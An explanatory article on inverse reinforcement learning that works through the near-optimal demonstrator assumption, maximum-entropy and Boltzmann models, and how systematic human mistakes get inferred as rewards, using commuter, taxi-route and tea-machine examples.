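# The near-optimal demonstrator assumption in inverse reinforcement learning, and how human suboptimality breaks it

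## Inferring goals from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what someone is trying to achieve from a record of what they do. These methods express the goal as a reward function, a rule that scores each step of a task. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the other direction, starting with a reward function and searching for behaviour that earns a high total. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) compare inverse reinforcement learning to revealed preference in economics. They say its uses include engineering tasks whose goal is hard to write by hand and the study of animal behaviour.

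Inferring a goal from behaviour requires an assumption about how well the demonstrator, the person or agent being observed, pursues that goal. Most methods assume that the demonstrator does about as well as possible. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) still describes a single optimal demonstrator as the typical starting point. But people forget, tire, misjudge and procrastinate, and a method that treats their errors as deliberate choices will infer goals they do not have.

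### A walk to work

Suppose a commuter walks from Home to an Office. Paths join Home to a Square, Home to a Park, the Park to the Square, and the Square to the Office. Each place is a state, and each choice of path is an action. The dynamics determine which state follows an action. Here each path always leads to the same place, but in general the next state can be random. The reward function assigns a number to each move. Every move has a reward of −1 for effort, and arriving at the Office adds 10, so the last move has a net reward of 9.

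Rewards that come later usually count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every move of delay. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from the start of the task to its end, and its return is the discounted total G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … With γ = 0.9, the direct walk through the Square has a return of −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1. The detour through the Park has a return of −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 9 = 5.39, which is 1.71 less than the direct walk.

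A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and it is stationary if these probabilities do not change over time. An optimal policy has the highest expected return. The long-run action value, written Q, is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on.

Q(s, a) = expected value of [ R(s, a, s′) + γ · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) ], where s′ is the next state

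At Home, Q is 7.1 for the path to the Square and 5.39 for the path to the Park. An optimal commuter picks the action with the larger Q in every state. The states, actions, dynamics, reward and discount factor together form a Markov decision process, called "Markov" because the next state depends only on the current state and action.

### Why behaviour does not settle the reward

An observer who knows the map and the rest of the setup, but not the reward function, tries to infer the rewards by watching the commuter take the direct route every morning. Several quite different reward functions are consistent with that behaviour.

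| Reward function | Home to Square | Home to Park | Park to Square | Square to Office | Return, direct | Return, via Park |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1 | −1 | −1 | 9 | 7.1 | 5.39 |
| All zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Doubled | −2 | −2 | −2 | 18 | 14.2 | 10.78 |
| Shaped | −1 | 8 | −11 | 9 | 7.1 | 5.39 |

An all-zero reward is consistent with any behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal, including the commuter's. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called this problem degeneracy and treated it as the key issue in all three of their algorithms. Doubling the reward is less serious because it changes the units but not the ranking of routes.

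The last row is the one that misleads. Anyone reading along it would conclude that the commuter loves the Park, since entering it earns 8. But leaving costs 11, and over the whole walk the bonus and the charge cancel. This is potential shaping. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward R by

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the table, Φ is 10 at the Park and 0 elsewhere. The added terms telescope along a trajectory, because the γΦ(s′) of one move cancels the −Φ(s) of the next after the latter is discounted by γ. This leaves −Φ(starting state), plus a term for the final state that is zero here and approaches zero over an endless task. Every trajectory from a given start therefore shifts by the same amount, so their order doesn't change. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that positive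 scaling and shaping always preserve the optimal policy, and that any other change may alter it unless one assumes more about the decision process.

More data does not resolve this ambiguity. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much of it remains after infinitely many demonstrations. By their test, the ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. The difference between the original and shaped rewards is therefore harmless for planning tomorrow's walk on the same map, because both send the commuter through the Square.

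Shaped rewards can fail when the map changes. Suppose a muddy new path opens from the Park straight to the Office, with a walking penalty of 3 instead of 1, so the net reward on arrival is 7. Under the original reward, the new route returns −1 + 0.9 × 7 = 5.3, and the Square is still better. A learner that uses the shaped rewards and adds the correct 7 for the new path computes 8 + 0.9 × 7 = 14.3 and chooses the new route. The shaped penalty for leaving the Park applied only to the old exits, and the demonstrations could not have shown that the new exit needed one too.

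Modelling the demonstrator's choices as partly random reduces the ambiguity about the reward but does not remove it. If the noise level is fixed, the frequency of each action shows how much better it is than the others. This rules out the all-zero reward, which would make every action equally likely, and fixes the reward's scale. However, two rewards still produce the same noisy policy exactly when they differ by a potential-based shaping term. Kang (2026) sets out the proof in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, and econometricians reached the same result in 2002 while studying sequences of consumer and worker choices. Econometricians usually resolve the remaining ambiguity by assuming that the reward of one action in each state is known. Another approach is to observe the demonstrator in more than one environment. According to Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring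 Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, two sufficiently different sets of dynamics can be enough.

### The behavioural model and the perfect demonstrator

So far, we have assumed that the commuter chooses well. Without some such assumption, the observer can learn nothing about the reward from the walks. A commuter who takes the Square every day might want to arrive early, or might want a long stroll and be bad at arranging one. The observer therefore needs a behavioural model, an assumed rule for how a reward function produces behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning runs that rule backwards. Even after the observer settles on a model, the ambiguities of shaping and scaling remain. Behaviour alone cannot resolve them, nor can it determine which model is correct.

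Ng and Russell took the strictest model available, in which the demonstrator is exactly optimal. Jordan Alexander recounts their central result in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018). Relabel the action the demonstrator takes in each state as action 1, and let R be a list of rewards, one per state. The observed policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

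Here P₁ and Pₐ are tables of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the two actions, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the long-run value of each state under the observed policy. The condition therefore requires that, from every state, the demonstrator's action leads on average to states at least as valuable as those any alternative leads to. Because the condition is linear in R, a standard linear-programming solver can search all the rewards that satisfy it. R = 0 is one of them. To avoid it, Ng and Russell preferred rewards that put the widest gap in value between the demonstrator's action and the next best, with a penalty on large rewards. These preferences are sensible, but Ng and Russell chose them and did not derive them from the data.

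If the observer assumes exact optimality, a single mistake can rule out every candidate reward. Suppose the observer knows every number in the commuter's reward except p, a possible bonus for entering the Park. From ninety-nine direct walks, the observer can infer only that p is at most 1.71, the reward lost by taking the detour. On the hundredth morning the commuter reaches the Square, absent-mindedly turns back Home, and sets out again. Turning back has a Q of −1 + 0.9 × 7.1 = 5.39, against 9 for walking on, and no permitted value of p changes that. Under exact optimality, that morning therefore has zero probability for every candidate reward.

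A different mistake could mislead the observer less obviously. If the commuter had instead wandered through the Park on the hundredth morning, exactly one value of p would fit, 1.71, at which the two routes tie. The observer would mistake a moment's inattention for a precise taste for parks, and still could not explain why a commuter indifferent between the two routes took one of them ninety-nine times.

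If the observer also has to infer all the other rewards, stray actions no longer cause a contradiction, but they can rule out every informative reward. Each stray action adds the constraint that it must be as good as the best action in that state. Once the demonstrator has tried every action in every state, the only rewards left are those under which all actions always tie, namely the all-zero reward plus shaping. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in a later method, where an imperfect expert can lead the algorithm to set every weight to zero.

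Records of human behaviour contain many actions that a perfect optimiser would not take. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) collected GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers over twelve weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. A model that always predicted the fastest route, based on road speeds, matched about 72% of the distance drivers covered on held-out trips. It reproduced at least 90% of the route on only 43% of those trips. Some of the mismatch must reflect things drivers care about besides time, and some must be error, but the figures don't show how much is due to each. Either way, a model that assigns probability zero to every departure from the best route cannot fit data like these.

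One response to human suboptimality, maximum margin planning, keeps the optimality requirement but penalises violations instead of ruling them out. Gammelli and colleagues think it copes well with an imperfect expert. Ziebart and colleagues objected that it has significant drawbacks when no single reward makes the observed behaviour clearly best, which they said happens often. They and others instead added noise to the model of behaviour, so that better choices are more likely but worse ones remain possible. The maximum-entropy model applies this idea to whole trajectories, and Boltzmann rationality applies it to single actions.

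### Copying a skill, or learning what someone wants

How much an error in the inferred reward matters depends on what the reward is used for. Skalse and Abate distinguish using it to learn what the demonstrator wants from using it for imitation, where it is a tool for reproducing a skill and need not match the demonstrator's real intentions.

For imitation there is a reassuring guarantee. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a learner can perform nearly as well as the expert, by the expert's own unknown standard, even if it never recovers the expert's reward. The argument is short. Assume the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as moves made, visits to the Park and arrivals at the Office, with a list of weights w whose length (in the geometric sense) is at most 1. Let μ be the expected discounted total of each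 feature under a policy. The policy's expected return is then w · μ, and

|w · μ(learner) − w · μ(expert)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(learner) − μ(expert)‖ ≤ ε

whenever the learner's feature totals lie within a distance ε of the expert's. The bound holds for every permitted w, so nobody has to know the right one. It does require that the list of features include whatever the expert cares about. It also protects the matched behaviour and not the reward that came out along the way. A learner that matches a commuter who detours one morning in a hundred loses 0.0171 a day on average, which is nothing much. A planner handed the inferred bonus of 1.71 regards the two routes as equal, and might take the Park every day.

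The second purpose has no such protection. Suppose an assistant uses the inferred bonus to plan the commuter's mornings, and a new gate reduces the true penalty for the detour from 1.71 to 1. The assistant now routes the commuter through the Park every day because the inferred bonus outweighs the penalty. The commuter has no interest in parks, so a single past slip leads to a loss of 1 every morning.

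Behaviour cloning copies the demonstrator's behaviour without inferring a reward, by training a policy directly on recorded states and actions. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of route and activity choice, advises against using it for welfare analysis, the study of whether a change leaves people better off, because cloning recovers no reward to measure that with.

Cloning also works poorly when the environment changes. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to cross a city quickly. A cloned policy contains instructions like "turn right at this junction", which are little help at a junction the expert never visited, whereas a reward that favours fast roads with few stop signs applies anywhere. Similarly, if roadworks close the commuter's path from Home to the Square, a clone of the direct walk has an instruction that nobody can follow and no record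 of what to do in the Park, while "each move costs 1, arrival earns 10" immediately gives the new best route. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) includes worked examples in which a policy transferred directly to a new environment behaves meaninglessly there. Ng and Russell had this advantage of rewards in mind when they called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". The muddy path is one reason to read "transferable" with care. The mobility review adds that a reward fitted in one city may have absorbed that city's congestion or the quirks of its sensors, and that only a stable preference will transfer to another city.

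Inferring a reward might also let the learner outperform its teacher. The commuter who detours one morning in a hundred has a suboptimality gap, the difference in expected return between the best policy and the observed one, of 0.0171. A learner that copies the commuter exactly will have the same gap, while one that plans with the true reward will have none. The gap would be much larger for a clumsy surgeon or a novice pilot. Assuming that the demonstrator is exactly optimal rules out any improvement, because the reward is then chosen to make the demonstrator's policy the best one. To do better than the demonstrator, the learner needs a behavioural model that allows for mistakes and correctly identifies where they occur.

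## The assumption that better trajectories are exponentially more likely

A behavioural model that allows for mistakes must give each mistake a probability. In the most widely used model, a trajectory's probability grows exponentially with its return. Ziebart and colleagues derived this rule in 2008 by looking for the distribution over trajectories that assumes as little as possible beyond what the demonstrations show. They did not base it on a study of how people make mistakes.

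### Deriving the maximum-entropy model

Ziebart and colleagues began, as Abbeel and Ng did, by requiring the learner to match the demonstrator's average feature totals. Many distributions over trajectories do this. From these, they chose the one with the greatest entropy, H(P) = −Σ P(τ) log P(τ), which measures how evenly a distribution P spreads its probability over the trajectories τ. Any other choice would favour some trajectories over others on grounds other than their features.

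Let f(τ) be the list of feature totals along trajectory τ, and f̃ their average over the demonstrations. The problem is to maximise H(P) subject to Σ P(τ)f(τ) = f̃ and Σ P(τ) = 1. Attach a list of multipliers θ to the first constraint and a single multiplier λ to the second, then set the derivative with respect to each P(τ) to zero:

−log P(τ) − 1 + θ · f(τ) + λ = 0

Solving for P(τ) gives an exponential of θ · f(τ), divided by a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. If θ lists the reward weights, θ · f(τ) is the return. Ziebart and colleagues left the formula in that form. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, writes the rationality coefficient β separately, which gives

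P(τ) = exp(βR(τ)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(βR(τ′)) over all trajectories τ′

At β = 0 every trajectory is equally likely, and as β goes to infinity, only the best ones keep any probability. Behaviour depends only on the product of β and the reward, so doubling one and halving the other leaves the behaviour unchanged.

Taking logarithms (natural ones throughout) gives the assumption in its plainest form:

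log P(τ) = βR(τ) − log Z

The log-probability is a straight-line function of return. People often describe the relation more loosely. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026), for instance, calls the probability "exponentially proportional" to the total reward. Strictly, even the log-probability is not proportional to the return, because of the log Z term. Under the model, a trajectory whose return is higher than another's by d is exp(βd) times as likely.

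In the commuter example from the previous section, the trajectory that turns back at the Square has a return of 3.85, and the direct walk has a return of 7.1. With β = 1, turning back is therefore about 26 times less likely than walking directly, whereas under exact optimality its probability was zero.

The detour through the Park on the hundredth morning also no longer forces the observer to a single strange conclusion. Suppose again that only p, the possible bonus for entering the Park, is unknown, and count only the two routes. A ratio of 99 direct walks to one detour gives β(1.71 − p) = log 99 ≈ 4.6. If the observer assumes β = 2.69, p is zero, which is correct. With β = 5 it is 0.79, and as β grows it approaches 1.71, the answer that exact optimality gave. With β = 1 it is −2.89, because a commuter that careless would enter the Park more often than one morning in a hundred unless they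 disliked it. From the same hundred walks, the observer can therefore infer that the commuter likes the Park, dislikes it or is indifferent, depending on how careful the observer assumes the commuter is.

### Twenty steps

Under the exponential assumption, people can still make frequent mistakes. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each offering a right action with reward 1 and a wrong action with reward 0, with no discounting and β = 1. If no step affects the next, the trajectory's probability is a product of 20 factors, one per step. The person then chooses the right action at each step with probability e/(1 + e) = 0.731 and the wrong one with probability 0.269.

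A perfect trajectory needs 20 correct steps, which has probability 0.731²⁰, or about 0.0019. Each mistake divides a trajectory's probability by e, so any given trajectory with ten mistakes is e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times less likely than the perfect one. But there are 184,756 ways to place ten mistakes among 20 steps, so together those trajectories are about 8 times as likely as the perfect one.

| Mistakes | Number of trajectories | Probability of each one | Probability of the whole group |
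|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0019 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 20 | 0.0007 | 1.4% |
| 5 | 15,504 | 0.000013 | 19.9% |
| 10 | 184,756 | 0.000000086 | 1.6% |

The demonstrator in this example makes 5.4 mistakes on average and almost never completes the task without one. Each imperfect trajectory is less likely than the perfect one, but there are so many of them that together they are far more likely. "Near-optimal" is therefore a loose name for the assumption unless β is large. At β = 5, the perfect trajectory has a probability of 87%, and the ten-mistake trajectories together have almost no probability.

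At any positive β, the model rules out a habit of preferring the worse option. The right action is always more likely than the wrong one, and a mistake that loses more reward is always less likely than one that loses less. The model also treats all 184,756 ten-mistake trajectories as equally likely, whether the mistakes are scattered or consecutive, which is doubtful for a demonstrator who tires.

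### Fitting the reward

Learning consists of choosing the weights θ that make the demonstrations as probable as possible. With β absorbed into θ, the average log-probability of the demonstrated trajectories is

L(θ) = θ · f̃ − log Z(θ)

The gradient of L gives the direction in which to adjust the weights. The first term contributes f̃. For the second, differentiating log Z gives Σ f(τ)exp(θ · f(τ)) / Z, which is the average of the feature totals under the model itself. So

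∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(τ)f(τ)

or observed feature totals minus predicted ones. If the demonstrator visits parks more often than the current weights predict, the weight on parks goes up. The adjustments stop when the two sides match, which is the constraint the derivation started from. For deterministic dynamics the problem has no false peaks, so climbing the gradient leads to the best fit. Because the totals match at that point, Abbeel and Ng's guarantee for imitation applies.

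In the 20-step task, the only feature is the number of right steps, and the fitted weight is log(right steps / wrong steps). A demonstrator who averages 14.6 right steps gets a weight of 1, and one who averages 18 gets 2.2. For someone who never errs, the weight grows without limit unless the fitting procedure penalises large weights, as that of Ziebart and colleagues in effect did. A demonstrator who averages only 6 right steps gets −0.85. The gradient contains no term for error, so a person who reliably picks the wrong action by mistake gets the same weight as one who wants it.

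Even this small task has over a million possible trajectories. Ziebart and colleagues avoided listing them with a two-pass calculation. The first pass works backwards from the end of the task and, for each state, adds up the exponentiated returns of all the paths that could follow. Ratios of these sums give the probability of each action. The second pass works forwards from the start and computes how often the model visits each state, which is enough to compute the gradient.

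They applied the method to their Pittsburgh taxi data, using a road network with more than 300,000 segments and 22 features such as road type, speed and kind of turn. To save time, they compared each trip with a smaller class of reasonably good routes, not every possible route. On held-out trips, the fitted model's most likely route matched 78.8% of the distance, against 75.3% for maximum margin planning and 72.4% for the fastest-route rule. It reproduced at least 90% of the route on 53% of trips. The improvements were statistically significant. However, the drivers were professionals in a city they knew, so this is a mild test of a model of human error.

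### When outcomes depend on luck

In the derivation, a trajectory depends only on the demonstrator's choices. When the environment is partly random, the 2008 model multiplies the exponential by the probability of each random outcome along the way:

P(τ) ≈ exp(βR(τ)) / Z × (product of the transition probabilities)

Ziebart and colleagues offered this formula as an approximation for cases where randomness has little effect on behaviour. When the effect is large, an observer who uses the formula treats chance outcomes as if people could choose them.

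*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) illustrates the problem with a simple map. A safe route reaches the goal in two moves, passing through a midpoint. A shortcut reaches the goal in one move half the time, and otherwise lands the traveller somewhere terrible. The goal is worth 1 and the terrible place −100, so the shortcut's expected return is −49.5. With γ = 0.9 and β = 10, the safe route has a return of 0.9 and a weight of e⁹. The lucky shortcut has a return of 1 and a weight of ½e¹⁰, which is larger. The unlucky shortcut has a weight of practically zero. After normalising, the formula gives the lucky shortcut a probability of 58%, although no policy can produce it more than half the time.

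This error also distorts the inferred reward. A sensible traveller always takes the safe route, which passes through the midpoint, but the formula predicts this on only 42% of trips. If the midpoint has its own feature, the gradient raises that feature's weight, and the observer mistakes ordinary caution for a preference for the midpoint.

The trouble comes from maximising the entropy of whole trajectories. Gleave and Toyer show that this entropy is the sum of two parts, one from the demonstrator's choices and one from the environment's randomness. Maximising the sum favours actions with uncertain outcomes. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the second part "bonus entropy". In *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) kept only the first part, called the causal entropy. "Causal" means that each action may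 depend on what has happened so far but not on future outcomes, as *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) explains.

Maximising causal entropy under the same feature-matching constraint gives a policy defined by a pair of equations, the soft Bellman equations:

Q_soft(s, a) = expected value of [ R(s, a, s′) + γ · V_soft(s′) ]

V_soft(s) = (1/β) · log Σₐ exp(β · Q_soft(s, a))

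The probability of action a in state s is then exp(β(Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s))). One solves the equations backwards from the end of the task. They resemble the ordinary equation for optimal values given earlier, except that a "soft" maximum replaces the maximum over actions. The soft maximum is at least as large as the true one, and the difference is greatest when several actions are nearly tied. A state with two equally good continuations has a soft value (log 2)/β higher than it would with only one, so having alternatives adds to a state's value.

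Because Q_soft now includes the average over s′, it gives the shortcut its true expected value of −49.5, compared with 0.9 for the safe route. The shortcut's probability therefore falls to practically zero.

When the dynamics are deterministic and there is no discounting, the correction changes nothing. The log-probability of a trajectory is β times the sum of Q_soft − V_soft over its steps. Each Q_soft equals the step's reward plus the next state's V_soft, so the intermediate V_soft terms cancel and leave β(R(τ) − V_soft(s₀)), where s₀ is the starting state. This is the 2008 model with log Z = βV_soft(s₀). *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also notes that the two models coincide in this case. With discounting, they no longer match exactly, and Gleave and Toyer have to discount the log-probabilities of later actions to restore the match.

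Ziebart and colleagues tested the 2010 version on a simulated helicopter. They produced five flawed demonstrations of hovering by adding noise to the actions of an optimal controller, then learned a cost function from them. The optimal controller for that function did at least as well as the demonstrations under the true cost function, and often better. Maximum margin planning did poorly because no cost function made the flawed flights optimal. The result supports the method when errors are random and centred on the right action, but the experiment did not test consistent errors, such as those of a pilot who always overcorrects.

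### Boltzmann rationality

The third common model, Boltzmann rationality, applies the exponential to single actions. The probability of action a in state s is proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q is the ordinary long-run value from the previous section, not Q_soft. Skalse and Abate list it, along with exact optimality and causal entropy maximisation, as one of the three models behind most inverse reinforcement learning. Roboticists often also use "Boltzmann" for the trajectory model.

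The two models agree in the 20-step task because no choice affects what comes later, but in general they do not. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good paths from A to B, where paths 1 and 2 share their first stretch and path 3 leaves separately. The maximum-entropy model gives each path a probability of one third. A Boltzmann-rational traveller first chooses between the shared stretch and path 3 with equal probability, then chooses between paths 1 and 2 if on the shared stretch. Path 3 therefore has a probability of one half, and the other two have one quarter each. On the way back from B to A, the forks fall in different places, so the traveller's probabilities change even though the paths are the same.

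The general rule, for deterministic dynamics without discounting, is

log P(τ) = β(R(τ) − V(s₀)) − Σ log N(s), summed over the states visited

Here V(s₀) is the best achievable return, and N(s) = Σₐ exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))) is roughly the number of good actions available in state s. The log-probability still rises with return, but it falls by log N(s) at every state that offers a choice of actions, so the best path may not be the most likely. If path 1's return is 0.4 higher than that of the other two and β = 1, Boltzmann rationality gives path 1 a probability of 36% and path 3 a probability of 40%. The maximum-entropy model gives path 1 43% and the others 29% each.

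Ziebart and colleagues fitted a version of Boltzmann rationality to the taxi data. It matched 77.3% of the distance, 1.5 percentage points less than the maximum-entropy model, and gave the drivers' actual routes a lower average log-probability (−7.91 compared with −6.85).

Boltzmann rationality assumes that the demonstrator may err at the current step but values each option as if they will never err again, so a narrow cliff path looks as safe to them as a wide road of the same length. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) describes a self-consistent variant in which the values take the demonstrator's own future noise into account. That variant can have more than one solution, although Cundy and Filan report no trouble from this in practice.

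### Neural networks and adversarial training

Later methods replaced the weighted list of features with more flexible reward functions but kept the exponential. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) used a neural network for the reward. The gradient is still a difference between demonstrated and predicted trajectories, but it uses the sensitivity of the network's output to its parameters instead of feature totals. Gleave and Toyer point out that the feature-matching argument no longer applies once the reward is non-linear, although the method still seems to work well. Without that argument, the method rests only on the assumption that demonstrators follow the exponential rule.

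Computing the predicted half of the gradient requires solving the whole task again after every change to the reward. Guided cost learning, a method from 2016, estimates this half from samples instead. It draws trajectories from a convenient policy and weights each by exp(return), which comes from the exponential model, divided by the probability of drawing that trajectory. It retrains the policy now and then so that its samples stay relevant.

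Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning is less explicit about the assumption. It trains a policy to imitate the demonstrator while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the policy's actions from the demonstrator's. With π(a | s) as the policy's probability of action a, the discriminator has the form

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s))

where f is the learned function. Training ends when the discriminator can do no better than guess. D is then ½ everywhere, so f(s, a) equals the logarithm of the demonstrator's own action probability. Up to that point the method has only described behaviour. Gleave and Toyer then take the last step, which treats the demonstrator as following the causal-entropy policy with β = 1, so that the same logarithm equals Q_soft − V_soft and contains information about the reward. If the demonstrator chose actions in some other way, f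 still describes the behaviour correctly and the interpretation is wrong. Both methods also rely on deterministic dynamics, guided cost learning throughout and the adversarial method for many of its main results.

Newer algorithms that avoid adversarial training make the same assumption. In *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025) show that four of them (SQIL, IQ-Learn, f-IRL and ML-IRL) explicitly or implicitly maximise the likelihood of the expert's actions under an exponential policy built on Q_soft. Their own method guarantees that every update raises this likelihood if the policy is computed exactly. This makes training more stable, but it cannot help when the demonstrator's mistakes follow another pattern, because the reward with the highest likelihood is then the wrong one. The exponential form also remains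 standard in teaching, and appears in the 2026 textbook by Gammelli and colleagues.

### Why an exponential?

Three separate arguments lead to the exponential form, and they support different things.

The case for maximum entropy is that it predicts behaviour cautiously. Ziebart and colleagues proved in 2010 that the causal-entropy policy minimises the worst-case log-loss, a penalty for giving low probability to what actually happens, over all behaviours that share the observed feature totals. The theorem does not show that the reward weights describe what a person wants. They enter the derivation as multipliers on a constraint, and Gleave and Toyer say only that the resemblance between the soft and ordinary Bellman equations makes it "(somewhat) justified" to read the weights as a reward. If a person has a strong bad habit, the method will match their feature totals with weights that describe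 the habit.

The second argument comes from mathematical psychology. Luce's choice axiom implies that each option has some positive desirability v, and that a person picks it with probability v divided by the sum of v over all the options. The odds between two options then do not depend on what else is available. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, trace the robotics model back to this rule, with v = exp(R), where R is the option's reward. The axiom does not require the exponential, since any positive function of reward would satisfy it. An exponential is convenient because it is the only continuous choice for which adding the same amount to every option's reward leaves all the odds unchanged.

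Costly deliberation comes closest to an account of why people make mistakes. Suppose thinking takes effort, and a person starts from default action probabilities π₀ and pays to move away from them. They choose π to maximise

Σ π(a)Q(a) − (1/β) · Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a))

The second sum measures how far π has moved from the default, and 1/β is the penalty per unit of that distance. The solution is π(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp(βQ(a)). If the person starts out indifferent, π₀ is the same for every action and the result is Boltzmann rationality. Cundy and Filan give this justification, following Ortega and Braun (2013). This account interprets β as a measure of how little effort thinking takes. It also explains why people avoid serious mistakes more reliably than minor ones.

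The weak point is the assumption that the person starts out indifferent. Few people begin a familiar task with no leanings, and an observer who leaves out π₀ will count any leaning as reward. Cundy and Filan raise a related worry. In their example, someone crossing a city chooses between walking and taking a taxi, and never thinks of borrowing a friend's bicycle, which might be the fastest way. An observer whose model includes every possible trajectory will assume the person considered the bicycle and rejected it, and may conclude that they like sitting in taxis. Cundy and Filan still find the model useful, and cite studies that used it to explain betting and attention to advertisements.

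### The problem of near-duplicate options

In 1960, the economist Gérard Debreu described a flaw in Luce's rule. Adding a copy of an existing option takes probability from all the other options. Bobu and colleagues restate the problem for movement. If a person can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and both paths are equally good, each has a probability of 50%. If we then add two more paths on the right that differ only slightly from the first, the rule gives each of the four paths 25%. The chance of going left falls by half, although nothing about the left path has changed.

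This problem is worse for trajectories than for ordinary choices, because a continuous space of movements contains endless slight variations of every path. Some regions contain many variations, while others, such as a narrow gap between two obstacles, contain few. In the three-path example, the maximum-entropy model's even split is attractive if the paths are really distinct. If paths 1 and 2 differ by a few metres at the end, the 50–25–25 split of Boltzmann rationality seems more natural, though the model produces it only because of where the fork is.

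Bobu and colleagues tested the prediction on people. They recruited 80 participants online, dropped three who failed an attention check, and showed each of the remaining 77 one of two versions of a small grid. In the version with one good path on each side, 47.5% chose the left. The other version added two similar paths on the right. Given the first result, the exponential rule predicts that the left share would fall to 23%, but it fell to 41%. The difference from the prediction was statistically significant, but only 37 people saw the second version, and choosing a drawn path on a screen is very different from steering a car.

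Their remedy, called LESS, divides each trajectory's weight by the amount of similar company it has:

p(τ) ∝ exp(R(τ)) / (total similarity of τ to all trajectories)

Similarity depends on the distance between feature totals, so a group of nearly identical trajectories together gets roughly the probability that one of them would get alone. LESS predicted 47.5% for the left path. The observed 41% was compatible with that prediction, but the sample of 37 was too small to detect a modest difference.

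The flaw also distorts how much an observer learns from each demonstration. A demonstration in a crowded region has many close rivals with almost the same return, so its probability stays low under any reward and the observer learns too little from it. The observer gives too much weight to a demonstration in a sparse region, where there are few rivals. In simulations, Bobu and colleagues found that inference worked better when the observer's model matched the one that generated the data, whether that was LESS or the exponential rule. They then asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. An arm can move in too many ways to list, so the observer has to compare each demonstration with a random sample of alternatives. In two of the three tasks, LESS gave more consistent answers across samples when it learned from a single demonstration, most clearly when the samples were small.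 The exponential rule was more consistent when learning from all 12 demonstrations together. These comparisons don't show which method was more accurate, because nobody knew the participants' true rewards.

LESS has its own difficulty, because someone must decide which trajectories count as similar. The 20-step task shows how much can depend on that choice. Suppose the only feature is the number of right steps, and we treat trajectories with identical features as one option. The 184,756 trajectories with ten mistakes then share a single weight of e⁻¹⁰ relative to the perfect run. With β still at 1, the perfect run's probability rises from 0.2% to 63%, and the average number of mistakes drops from 5.4 to 0.6. An observer who watches someone make 5.4 mistakes on average would infer β = 1 (a fairly careful person) if every trajectory is a separate option, and about 0.14 (someone who barely cares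 about the task) if only the total matters.

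## How systematic mistakes are read as goals

The exponential rule cannot represent a mistake that a demonstrator makes most of the time, so the observer can account for such a mistake only by changing the reward it infers.

Steinhardt and Evans give everyday examples on the AI Alignment Forum. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes they knew the opening hours will infer that they wanted a walk and not a drink. If someone keeps forgetting their passwords, an observer who sees only their keystrokes might infer that they intend to keep resetting them. Limits on physical ability can mislead observers in the same way. In *Getting to Know One Another*, Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020) had a person and a robot shop together from a list that only the person knew, when neither could pick up every item. A robot that does not know what its partner can pick up may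 conclude that the partner doesn't want the items left on the shelf.

### Frequent choices earn reward

Suppose an office machine offers tea and coffee, and a worker values tea at 1 more than coffee. An observer who doesn't know this fixes β at 1 and tries to infer d, the reward of tea minus the reward of coffee. Under the exponential rule, the worker picks tea with probability

P(tea) = exp(d) / (1 + exp(d))

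As with any feature, d rises while the worker gets tea more often than the model predicts, and settles where the predicted and observed shares agree, at

d = log(share of tea / share of coffee)

The worker's real preference is the same in every row of this table, and only the mistakes differ.

| Circumstances | Share of tea | Inferred d |
|---|---|---|
| The worker takes care | 95% | 2.94 |
| The worker is usually in a hurry | 60% | 0.41 |
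| Each label sits closer to the wrong button | 30% | −0.85 |

In the last row, the observer wrongly infers that the worker prefers coffee to tea. The worker reaches for tea but gets coffee seven times out of ten, so an assistant that acts on the inferred reward will bring them coffee.

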